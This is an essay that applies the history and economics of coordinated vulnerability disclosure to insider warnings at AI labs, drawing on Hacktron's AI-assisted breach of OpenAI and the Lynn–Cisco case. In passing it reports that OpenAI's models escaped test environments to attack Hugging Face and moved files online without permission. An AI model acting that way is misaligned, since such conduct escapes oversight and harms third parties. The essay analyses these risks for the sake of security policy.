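# Vulnerability disclosure rules as a model for warnings from inside AI labs

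## How coordinated disclosure works and what an AI lab has to protect

Coordinated disclosure is the usual procedure in computer security for handling unrepaired flaws. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the organisation that can repair it. Both sides keep it secret during the repair, and the finder publishes afterwards, or on an agreed or announced date. According to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*, Microsoft proposed the concept in 2010 and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since adopted it. The alternative, full disclosure, means publishing all details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Supporters of the two practices have long disagreed about whether secrecy protects users or mainly protects the company.

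Security researchers developed this procedure for software bugs. Some employees of AI companies may now know that a powerful model is poorly protected, or that their company skipped a test for dangerous behaviour. As with a bug, disclosing this publicly might force a repair, but it might also help someone break in. Whether the procedure can help such an employee depends on what each of its parts does. A report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, received in the summer of 2026 included most of those parts.

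### Hacktron's report to OpenAI

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini are researchers at Hacktron, a start-up that looks for security flaws in other companies' software. *Hacking OpenAI*, the timeline they published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), puts their first access between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July 2026, when they took control of the server behind OpenAI's public help forum. Between 08:00 and 10:00 they filed a report through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. That afternoon they went further, entering several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, from there, proposing a harmless change to a file in the company's internal code repository to prove they could reach it. They added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI, and stopped at about 15:30. At 22:49 OpenAI replied that it had fixed the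 problem. By Hacktron's count, this was roughly 14 hours after the first submission.

According to the researchers' own timeline, they took the most intrusive step after OpenAI had already received a report. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* instead describes them as proving their access first and reporting afterwards.

In security terms, the three researchers were the finders. OpenAI was the vendor, the organisation that makes the flawed system and can fix it. The term is used even though OpenAI runs this login system for itself. The weakness that let someone who controlled a forum take over staff accounts was a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break a system's security. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. People can know of a vulnerability for a long time without having an exploit,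 though AI models have made exploits easier to develop. Tom's Hardware reports that Hacktron's attempts failed with one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded with its successor, Opus 5.

On the same day, Hacktron also reported to a second vendor, Discourse, which makes the forum's software. Discourse answered on 26 July, had a fix ready on the 27th, and on the 28th published an advisory with instructions for everyone who runs their own copy. The advisory mattered because a fix protects only the people who install it. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* that the developers of one component inside the forum software had repaired the relevant code about a year earlier, but the repair had never reached OpenAI's forum. Only OpenAI could fix the login flaw, however, and customers had nothing to install.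 The Hacker News, a security news site, noted on 19 September that OpenAI had still not described that flaw in public.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September and marked the report as resolved. The researchers' post is dated 13 September, and they announced the hack on X on 18 September. During the seven weeks between the report and the post, the OpenAI half of the story was under embargo, meaning that those who knew of the vulnerability kept it secret. Even after the embargo ended, the researchers withheld the link to their proposed code change because OpenAI asked them to.

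In this case the embargo continued after the fix, so a slow vendor was not a concern. OpenAI's written policy asks finders not to share details while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a timeline for publication once a fix or a sufficient stopgap is in place. Under those terms, a slow repair prolongs the secrecy. A finder who objects can set a disclosure deadline, the date on which the finder will publish even if no fix exists. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Hacktron's stated practice is less strict. Its *Advisories* page says it will publish once a fix is available, and lists flaws in several products as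 "pending", with the product and severity but no details an attacker could use directly. One entry, for a flaw in products of the software company WSO2, shows a report on 7 May 2026 and publication on 6 August, so a three-month embargo is not unusual for Hacktron, which has also seen a flaw fixed within a day.

The remaining role in the procedure is the coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finder and vendors and can decide when to publish. Hacktron did not use one. AI labs already accept that a vendor's wish to keep a flaw quiet has limits, at least when the flaw is in someone else's product. OpenAI reserves the right, in certain circumstances, to report such a flaw to government bodies such as CISA, or to the public, without the vendor's consent. Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude, will give other vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws that it reports from January 2027,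 and aims to turn to a coordinator if a vendor has not replied after 15 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

### The quarrel over the report

Relations between the two sides were worse than the timeline suggests. According to a New York Times investigation carried by the Indian news site DT Next, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's vulnerabilities. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Pedhapati told the newspaper. Stuckey later apologised.

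OpenAI could reasonably be grateful for the information and still dislike how the finders obtained it, though. Its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse-hosted forum, and the company said when it paid that the award recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The finders had broken into a system they had not been invited to test, which belonged partly to a third company, and had then used the result to enter employees' accounts.

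The sum was small compared with the rewards OpenAI introduced soon afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports a general increase, with base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products. Exceptional flaws could already earn up to $100,000, and new bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000. Hacktron was paid on 1 September, too early to benefit, because OpenAI topped up only awards made in the 30 days before the announcement. The researchers' company did gain a partnership with OpenAI, which its chief executive, Zhang, announced in November in *Partnering with OpenAI*. The two companies would work together on finding flaws in OpenAI's systems.

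### Model weights and what else a lab guards

Hacktron gained access to source code. According to Deutscher, The Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", presumably its methods for building models. The researchers say they neither studied nor downloaded the code. The Turkish newspaper Dünya adds in *Üç araştırmacı Claude ile OpenAI’nin sistemine girdi* that nothing points to a theft of model weights, though this looks like the newspaper's own inference.

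A large language model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text to compute a reply. Training adjusts the weights over months on thousands of expensive chips and produces a set of files. Anyone who can read the files can copy them and get a model that performs identically, without paying to train it.

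This is why a theft of weights differs from most other breaches. After Hacktron's report, OpenAI closed the login flaw and, according to Dünya, revoked the access tokens that might have been exposed, so a stolen login would have stopped working. A lab cannot revoke a copied model. It still has its own files, so it may not notice the theft. The thief runs the model on other machines, where the lab cannot monitor use or ban an account, and can train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. When somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, days after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers, takedown requests did not get them back. Running a frontier model takes serious hardware, which limits who could profit from stealing one, but a thief without the hardware can sell the files or post them.

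A late fix is therefore worth less for model weights than for other systems. A company that repairs a leaky login system after one intrusion still stops the next one, but a lab that tightens its storage after someone has copied the weights protects only its next model.

There is little public evidence about who has tried to steal model weights. A foreign intelligence service would have the strongest mix of motive, patience and hardware, but a competitor or a criminal looking for a buyer might also try. Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest possible routes, although none is a known attempt to steal weights. The Hacker News reports that in May, malicious code planted in software that developers use infected two employees' devices and copied a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. In October, police arrested a former employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording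 device in the company's offices. Court filings mention his contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but the charge concerns secretly recorded conversations, and he has not been convicted. Labs also have to consider the risk from their own systems. DT Next reports that OpenAI's models have moved files onto the open internet without permission.

That last worry is about keeping models from causing harm, which a lab has to do in addition to preventing theft. Anything it does for this purpose is a safety measure, such as testing a model before release, monitoring what it does, or filtering out attempts at misuse. A safety measure can fail even when no one has broken into the lab's systems.

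### Three kinds of weakness

An employee of a lab may know of weaknesses on either side of this, and they call for quite different repairs.

The simplest kind is a specific technical flaw that someone can close quickly, such as OpenAI's login flaw. It was in an identifiable place, a small group of engineers could repair it, and anyone with the original exploit could check whether the exploit still worked. Software disclosure developed around flaws like this, which helps explain why the Hacktron case moved so fast.

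A broad weakness can't be fixed in a single place. Suppose that 800 employees can copy a lab's model weights and only 40 of them need to. Engineers can't patch that overnight, because managers have to decide who loses access and teams have to rebuild tools that relied on it, which slows research in the meantime. It is also hard to say whether the problem is fixed when 200 people have access or only when 60 do. The malware incident in May shows why the number matters. The attackers reached repositories that the two affected employees could open, so those employees' permissions limited the damage.

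One report can contain both kinds. The login flaw let Hacktron into staff accounts, but those accounts were worth entering because employees had connected them to the code repository and potentially to Slack and email. OpenAI closed the flaw within the day. Dünya reports that it also began to review internal permissions, which is slower work with no obvious end. Pedhapati's public criticism also addressed this wider problem. He asked, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" and faulted the company for relying on other firms' software for critical infrastructure.

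The remaining kind is a weak or skipped safety measure. Before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate, according to DT Next. This weakness caused harm without an outside attacker exploiting it. Fixing such a weakness is partly technical work, but mostly it requires the lab to decide to spend the time, and perhaps to release the model later. How much a public description would help a wrongdoer varies. Knowing that a lab skipped a test is of little use to a criminal, but the exact wording that gets past a filter against weapons questions is close to an exploit.

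### How an insider differs from an outside finder

An insider warning is a report by a current or former lab employee or contractor that security or safety measures are weak. Like Hacktron's researchers, the person who gives one knows something the public does not, but their situations are otherwise not very similar.

Hacktron's researchers had no employer's secrets to keep when they began. OpenAI publicly invites hackers acting in good faith to look for flaws and report them, and outsiders who dislike its terms can decline the bounty, though they may then lack legal protection. An employee sees the flaw because the lab gave them access, normally under a contract that forbids sharing what they see. For the employee, the embargo starts on the first day of the job, before there is any flaw to report, and continues after the flaw is fixed. Hacktron entered staff accounts without permission to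 prove its point and ended up with a partnership, but an employee who did the same with a colleague's account would more likely face legal trouble.

Insiders also know about decisions. Hacktron could show that the login system was weak, but it could not know whether anyone at OpenAI had already noticed the problem or put off fixing it. An employee may have read the email in which a manager turned the repair down. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a private report tells the vendor something new, but when a safety measure is skipped, the people in charge often know already because they decided to skip it. An outsider is also unlikely to discover that decision independently. Attackers can search software for a bug that a finder has reported, increasingly with the help of AI models, but they cannot scan a company's systems for a choice made in a meeting. Because few people were in the meeting,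 the content of a warning can also identify the person who gave it.

Employees who warn about their own lab also risk their salary and their standing in a small industry, and often their shares in the company. Hacktron, by contrast, finds flaws for a living, and a well-publicised hack is good advertising even when the bounty is only $6,500. Being inside does have some advantages. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, told the New York Times that his report of a flaw exposing users' chat logs sat in OpenAI's official bounty channel until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. An employee can go straight to the right engineer, but the two may have the same manager. A lab should also watch its staff for signs of theft, and it may find it hard to tell an employee gathering evidence for a warning from one gathering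 secrets to sell.

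## The dispute over full and coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a security flaw usually told the vendor privately, and often the vendor did nothing. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier blamed the way CERT, a clearinghouse opened in 1988, handled flaw reports. According to Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, CERT checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Because CERT waited however long the fix took, the vendor had no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

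Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, gave researchers a way round this. They could post the full details of a flaw, and administrators, journalists and attackers would all read them at the same time. Schneier says vendors then scrambled to release patches, partly so they could put out press releases about how quickly they had done it.

Vendors complained that they had no chance to respond before a flaw became public. In June 2000 a hacker using the pseudonym rain forest puppy answered them by posting a set of rules for his own reports on the Bugtraq mailing list. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) said that others were free to use or change the rules. The first version gave a vendor two days to acknowledge a report and five more before publication. Koch (2000) reports in *Hacking For The Common Good?* that Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown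 University, called the approach "pretty good" but thought the limits too short. She also worried that his request for credit and compensation could look like extortion, and she asked about his willingness to publish tools for attack. He replied that if vendors were given lots of time, they would "take it because they can," and that they didn't have to fix anything in five days as long as they stayed in touch. By compensation, he said, he meant things like a full copy of the product.

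He revised the rules that October after receiving more than 400 suggestions. The new version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), gave the vendor five working days to reply and then required it to update the finder at least every five days. A vendor that kept in touch could expect more time. That same month, CERT/CC (2000), as CERT now called itself, announced that it would start publishing reports after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases.

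The following year, several worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, did a great deal of damage. One of them, Code Red, used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* describes how suspicion fell on eEye Digital Security, which had found the flaw and posted information about it. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked the wider practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people might use them. Schneier replied in his newsletter a month later.

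### The case for publishing

Schneier describes a flaw's danger as a curve on a graph over time. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw and rises as news of it spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can run. After a patch appears, the danger falls, but never to zero, because many people don't install patches. Schneier calls the area under this curve the window of exposure, and both sides of the dispute want to make it smaller. People who favour publishing accept more danger at first because they expect the patch to arrive much sooner.

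Supporters of full disclosure argue that vendors ignore private reports. The CERT years are one piece of evidence, and Google's researchers later had a similar experience. According to Google Project Zero (2019), they spent more than a decade reporting privately and letting vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Still, a finder can put pressure on a vendor without publishing at once. Schneier himself wanted researchers to tell the vendor that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. Vendors' neglect of private reports is a good argument for a credible threat to publish, but a weaker one for publishing everything on the first day.

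The next premise is that attackers may already know about a flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders. Schneier says that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor heard about it. Probably the best reply came later, in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). Microsoft concedes that "very limited attacks" may be happening unnoticed, but says that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once the details are public. This fits Schneier's own graph, since a flaw is less dangerous to most users when one intelligence service knows about it than when many amateur attackers do. The strength of the premise depends on how often people independently find the same flaw.

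Supporters of publishing also say that users can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about a flaw. Users could sometimes do so without a patch. When Schneier wrote, the research firm Gartner was advising companies to abandon Microsoft's web server. Culp objected that administrators need the fix or a workaround but don't need to know how the flaw works, just as a person with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one. That seems right about the mechanism, but users still need to know how serious the flaw is. Rain forest puppy told Koch that clients constantly asked whether a flaw was in exploitable form, and saw no need to fix it if it wasn't.

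Schneier thought details were necessary for a similar reason. A vendor can deny that a vaguely described flaw exists, or dismiss it as theoretical if there is no working code. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical. Potential buyers had to decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel, with no way to check.

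Finally, people in the field learn from published flaws. Schneier argues that without publication everyone makes the same mistakes separately, and Project Zero uses discussions of old flaws to design software in which whole classes of bug are harder to exploit. The benefit is real, but it rarely depends on publishing quickly, because a researcher can teach the same lesson a month after the fix.

### The case for secrecy

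Culp mainly argued that publishing details gives attackers information they would otherwise lack. He pointed to five worms from the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some worm authors had reused the published file names and code. Culp told Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, that the worms answered the question "with actual data and conclusively".

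The worms show that these particular attackers copied published work. They don't settle whether publication does more harm than good, because Culp counted only flaws that ended in a worm and left out any that were repaired because of publication before anyone attacked. His case is also weakened by the fact, which he reported himself, that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. Finders who kept quiet until the patch and then published the exploit would still have helped the same attackers. Stopping them would have required finders never to publish the exploit, and rain forest puppy thought even this would only delay attackers for the 24 hours it takes to write their own. Project Zero adds that attackers can quickly work out what a patch repaired by studying it.

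Another argument for secrecy is that fixes take time. A hurried patch can break things, and Katie Moussouris pointed out in Microsoft's 2010 essay *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that a failure in 1% of tests could affect millions of customers. One flaw may also exist in several products. In 2001 Culp told Lemos that Microsoft had already fixed a flaw in Windows XP but would say nothing about it until patches for its other products were ready. An outside finder, though, can't easily tell careful testing from neglect, which is why rain forest puppy asked for regular contact and set no date for the repair.

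The last argument is that users install fixes late. Culp observed that few people had applied the patches that would have stopped the worms. Schneier agreed that few had, but blamed the patches, which were too numerous and often badly tested. If users are a year behind, though, keeping quiet until the patch comes out protects few of them. Users may also be slow because the vendor has played down the danger.

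Culp and Schneier were closer than the tone of their essays suggests. Culp wanted vendors to hear about flaws and customers to learn what a flaw could do to them, and he asked for restraint rather than new laws. Schneier thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when exploiting them would do serious harm. They still disagreed about whether researchers should publish demonstration code and whether a finder may publish while the vendor is working on a fix.

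### Michael Lynn and the Cisco routers

In January 2005 Michael Lynn was a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), a computer security company. Cisco, which dominated the market for the routers that direct internet traffic, had just announced a flaw that could make a router restart. It wouldn't give ISS the details, so ISS managers asked Lynn to take Cisco's operating system apart to find the flaw. He found a different one, which let an attacker take control of the router. Most of this account comes from Lynn himself, in an interview published as *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005). Lynn said Cisco replied that ISS was lying and that such an attack was impossible, and that his managers then told him to prove Cisco wrong.

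In *Cisco Security Hole a Whopper* (Zetter, 2005), Lynn said that Cisco released a fix in April but didn't tell customers how serious the flaw was. On 14 June a Cisco engineer visited ISS in Atlanta, watched the attack work and was impressed. A few weeks later ISS wanted to give the full working exploit to all its sales engineers and to the staff who tested clients' defences. Lynn warned that it would leak, and a colleague answered, "That's Cisco's problem." Lynn resigned on the spot, but stayed only because ISS agreed to let him control who could see the exploit.

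Lynn's employer, ISS, had submitted his talk to Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and both ISS and Cisco at first approved it, according to *Black Hat Organizer Unbowed* (2005). Then they changed their minds. Cisco asked Lynn to wait a year, until it could release a new version of the operating system. ISS told him to cut every mention of reverse engineering or cancel the talk, and threatened to fire him if he did neither. Two days before the talk, Cisco demanded that his slides be removed from the conference materials. Its workers tore 20 pages out of the printed programme, according to Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005), and the company ordered 2,000 CDs destroyed.

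Lynn gave the talk anyway on 27 July. He had resigned again that day or the day before (reports differ). Before he finished, audience members were on the phone telling their IT departments to patch their routers.

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference organisers immediately. *More Tales From 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005) describes how Granick settled the case on Lynn's behalf within 24 hours. Lynn agreed to return his Cisco material and to stop discussing the presentation. FBI agents arrived at the conference hours after the lawyers filed the settlement. The FBI investigated Lynn for allegedly stealing trade secrets and closed the case that November.

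Lynn refused to wait because he thought Cisco's next version, already in testing, would make things worse. At the time, attackers had to take over routers one at a time, but a single exploit could have spread as a worm among routers running the new version. He also thought customers never patched their routers because they believed nothing could go wrong with them, and he wanted to change that habit while there was time.

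Ward (2005), in *Thanks, Mike Lynn -- Thanks for Nothing*, admired Lynn's courage but thought he was wrong, because hackers were now working overtime to break into the routers. A report that LinuxSecurity reposted describes half a dozen researchers quietly trying to compromise two Cisco routers that week. They argued that Cisco's attempt at censorship had led to it. Cisco said the talk had disclosed no new flaw and only explored ways to extend attacks on known ones. If so, there was less to protect than the lawsuit implied, although a technique that makes many flaws more dangerous is arguably more useful to an attacker than one flaw that Cisco had already patched.

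Lynn's position was close to that of an employee at an AI lab. He learned of the weakness at work, his employer had a claim on the research, and he lost his job by speaking. But he worked for ISS, not the vendor, so he couldn't see why Cisco had played the flaw down. He also had the big advantage that a fix existed and his listeners could install it. His first resignation may be the more useful precedent. Nobody outside ISS knew of the plan to pass the exploit around, and by resigning Lynn stopped it without telling the public. This worked while ISS still wanted him on stage. By late July the company cared more about Cisco, and his objections had little influence.

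### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In a statement after the settlement, Cisco complained of "continued irresponsible public disclosure", according to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw*. "Irresponsible" came from "responsible disclosure", a term in common use by then. Three years earlier, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) had proposed a standard for the whole industry. The proposal did not simply favor vendors, as much of the draft came from rain forest puppy's policy, with matching duties for vendors added, according to Christey (2002) in *it's all about timing*.

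Vendors used "responsible disclosure" more narrowly than Schneier did. In 2010, Moussouris described their usual definition as the finder telling only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. By that definition, a finder who publishes before then is irresponsible, even if the vendor has ignored the report for a year. Schneier also supported responsible disclosure, but he meant giving the vendor a limited head start. Supporters of responsible disclosure could therefore disagree about what a finder should do when no patch came.

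By 2010 Chris Wysopal himself thought the word "responsible" was "too loaded", and in July Microsoft replaced it with "coordinated". Moussouris credited the new term to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. Microsoft often gets credit for the concept, but Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* reported at the time that the company admitted it was mainly changing the name. Microsoft also made some changes of substance, such as letting the finder and vendor publish details before a patch if attacks were already under way, a condition that outsiders could observe. If a vendor didn't respond at all, Microsoft suggested that the finder try an advisory with limited details before publishing everything.

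The new word, "coordinated", describes what people do and leaves open who is to blame when coordination fails. This helps an employee with a warning, because a lab can refuse to coordinate just as a finder can. But Microsoft still held that anyone who broadly released details outside its guidelines was putting customers at unnecessary risk.

### The arguments applied to an AI lab

Microsoft's definition of coordinated disclosure covers online services as well as software, so as written it already applies to a lab's servers. But the arguments over disclosure developed around products that other people install and run, whereas a lab runs its most important systems itself.

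This does not affect the premise that vendors ignore private reports. The two employees' warnings about monitoring at OpenAI and Patrick Wardle's stalled bug report suggest that labs can be slow to act as well. These are only anecdotes, though, and nobody outside the labs can count the warnings that led to a quiet repair. A lab has a selfish reason to protect its weights from theft, because they are very expensive. It has less selfish reason to run a safety test that delays a release, so a private warning about a skipped test seems easier to ignore than one about weak security.

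Attackers may already know of weaknesses at a lab, too. An intelligence service that had found a way to reach the model weights would have good reason to keep it secret. Different people can also find the same flaw within a short time. Lynn said that Cisco had found the flaw he demonstrated about two weeks before he did. Whether attackers already know matters less for a skipped safety test, because the harm may not need an outside attacker, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Secrecy may delay an attack that exploits a software bug, but it does not restrain a model that nobody is monitoring properly.

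Culp's argument about arming attackers is stronger for model weights. Project Zero has a good answer for ordinary software. It argues that anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack from another flaw, so publishing a few unfixed flaws changes little. That answer depends on attackers being able to study the software. They can install Windows and look for flaws as long as they like, but they don't have that kind of access to a lab's internal network. An employee who describes which accounts can reach the weights and which alarms don't work may save even a very capable attacker months of spying. A lab also can't take the weights back after a theft. Schneier's exception for critical systems that nobody can easily fix seems to apply here, at least when the weakness is as broad as hundreds of employees having unnecessary access.

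Labs can rely less on the other arguments for secrecy. Broad weaknesses do take time to repair, but OpenAI closed the login flaw within a day of Hacktron's report. When a lab repairs its own server, customers have no update to install, so the lab has less reason than Microsoft had to keep quiet afterwards. The exceptions are weaknesses that other labs also have and software that a lab shares with others, such as Discourse's forum software in the Hacktron case.

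The argument that people learn from published flaws applies in part to AI labs. Other labs and academics who study safety measures could learn from a monitoring failure. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and someone could warn them directly. Everyone else can usually wait until the flaw is fixed, as with software.

The argument for full disclosure that weakens most when applied to AI labs is that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw. Lynn's listeners could phone someone who had a router and a patch. If an OpenAI employee gave a similar talk explaining how to reach the company's model weights, only OpenAI's staff could fix the flaw. Customers can respond to flaws that expose their own data, for example by deleting old chats or disconnecting a lab's tools from their code. But they can't stop a thief from copying a model, and the people the thief later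 harms may never have been customers. Publishing the details would therefore help attackers directly, and would help everyone else only by putting pressure on the lab.

One reply is that pressure matters a lot, because customers, investors and governments can act even though they can't install a patch. Gartner's advice in 2001 was an example. A large company could switch to another lab, though it would probably do so more readily over exposed data than over badly guarded weights, and it may not know whether the other lab is any better. Investors have a reason to care about theft, because they would lose money if a competitor got a free copy of the model. They may feel differently about a safety test that delays a profitable release. Governments can do more by passing rules, demanding answers and helping a lab defend itself against foreign spies. Officials sometimes listen. After Lynn's talk,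 the US government's computer emergency team asked him to come to Washington and help with national strategy.

This reply is a convincing argument for telling someone, but none of these groups needs a public exploit. Customers and investors mainly need to know that a serious weakness exists and how long the lab has left it unfixed. Officials may need the technical details, but they can receive them privately.

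Schneier's point about vague claims is still a problem here. If an employee says publicly only that a lab's security is weak, the lab can answer as Intel answered Ferguson. Customers would then have to decide whom to believe, and investors could check only what the lab let them see. A government with the power to inspect the lab could check the claim itself, without anyone having to publish the flaw.

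## When publishing a weakness prevents more harm than it causes

Culp pointed to worms and Schneier to vendors who ignored private reports, but neither could predict which effect would be larger for a particular flaw. In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, proposed a way to do so in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He wanted to know when each of two seemingly contradictory slogans is right: the computer security experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships."

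### Swire's two effects

The two main variables in Swire's model are how much disclosure helps attackers, by telling them something they wouldn't otherwise have found, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them what to repair or alerting more people who can repair it. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, called the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks each variable as high or low without attaching numbers.

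Disclosure improves security when it helps defenders a lot and attackers only a little. Swire associates this case with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct. If disclosure mostly helps attackers, secrecy is better, which is why armies don't publish maps of their minefields. When both effects are small, disclosure makes little difference. When both are large, it makes sense to share the information with selected defenders and try to keep it from everyone else.

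Swire also explains why software so often falls into the open-source case. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. How long it keeps working depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence in the meantime. Someone who owns a copy of Windows can attack it thousands of times at home, at no risk, and post the results, so secrets about it don't last. Secrecy helps an eavesdropper much more, because the people being overheard learn very little from each call.

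An AI lab's weaknesses differ on these variables. A filter that stops a model from answering weapons questions resembles off-the-shelf software, since anyone with an account can try many wordings and share the ones that work. The defenses around the model weights are more like a minefield, because an outsider gets few attempts, each one risks setting off an alarm, and failed attempts may teach the attacker little. Disclosing a weakness in those defenses would help attackers a lot and would hardly help defenders outside the lab.

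Swire announced his paper on a mailing list called Full Disclosure, in a message titled *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), and got some hostile replies. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected the claim that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. He asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then asked whether Swire would know if someone had stolen his chair. Hacking is indeed harder to notice, but Swire's variables can probably account for this, because a defender who doesn't notice an attack can't change anything in response. The difference matters a great deal for model weights, which a thief can copy unnoticed.

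In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a message to another mailing list, Byrden (2004) objected that supporters of disclosure don't want to disclose every detail. The high and low rankings do hide the choice of how much detail to disclose, which Culp had already pointed to when he separated what administrators need from what attackers need.

A defender may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to security. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition as a separate motive, as when a company protects a trade secret. A lab that asks an employee to keep quiet about poorly secured model weights may have both motives, and the employee can't easily tell which is stronger.

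### A planner, a vendor and a deadline

Even a well-informed defender may decide that a repair isn't worth the money. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem with a vendor and a planner who acts in the public interest, as CERT/CC is supposed to. The planner decides how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor, knowing when the flaw will be disclosed, decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, but users suffer most of the damage from a slow one.

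In simplified notation, T is the length of the secret period and τ (tau) is the time the vendor takes to release the patch. C(τ) is the cost of having it ready by then, and D(τ, T) is the damage that attacks do to users. The vendor bears only a share of this damage, λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1. It may lose some customers, for example. So the vendor chooses τ to minimise

C(τ) + λD(τ, T),

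while the planner would like it to minimise

C(τ) + D(τ, T).

Suppose, with invented figures, that each day without a patch does $100,000 of damage and that the vendor bears a tenth of it. The vendor will pay at most $10,000 to finish a day sooner, although that day is worth $100,000 to everyone together. If publication triples the daily damage, the vendor's share rises to $30,000, so it will pay more for speed. This mechanism is rather unpleasant because the planner exposes users to greater danger to increase the vendor's losses.

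Arora and colleagues find that the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and that the planner should respond by shortening the secret period. Sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure, so users never face a flaw that is public and unpatched. The model also gives some support to people who distrust vendors' requests for more time, because a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner has more leverage and should publish even earlier, but total harm can still rise because other users can't use the workaround.

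A vendor whose λ is zero bears none of the extra damage from delay, so no deadline will make it hurry. An AI lab bears part of the loss if its weights are stolen, but not most of the harm if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals. The lab's share of the harm from a skipped safety test may be close to zero until something goes wrong in public. Publicity can raise that share, because customers and officials start asking questions. A public notice that names the lab and the deadline but not the flaw might therefore give the lab a stronger reason to act quickly without making an attack much easier.

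An employee also differs from the planner in the model. CERT/CC handles many reports, so vendors can see that it publishes when it says it will. An employee with one warning has no such record, and the lab may reasonably doubt that someone who could lose their salary and shares will publish.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a hacker who chooses whether to search for new flaws. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, which some users don't think worth installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can find an unknown flaw with little effort. Otherwise the update may reveal a flaw that the hacker would have had to work hard to find. Users who don't install updates matter less for a lab, but the condition about search effort still applies, because publishing a weakness helps outsiders more if they would have struggled to find it.

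### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have tried to estimate this help to attackers by measuring rediscovery, when someone independently finds a flaw that another person already knows about. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of four software projects for serious flaws that at least two parties had reported. They counted each flaw once, no matter how many duplicate reports it had.

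| Software | Period | Flaws | With a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
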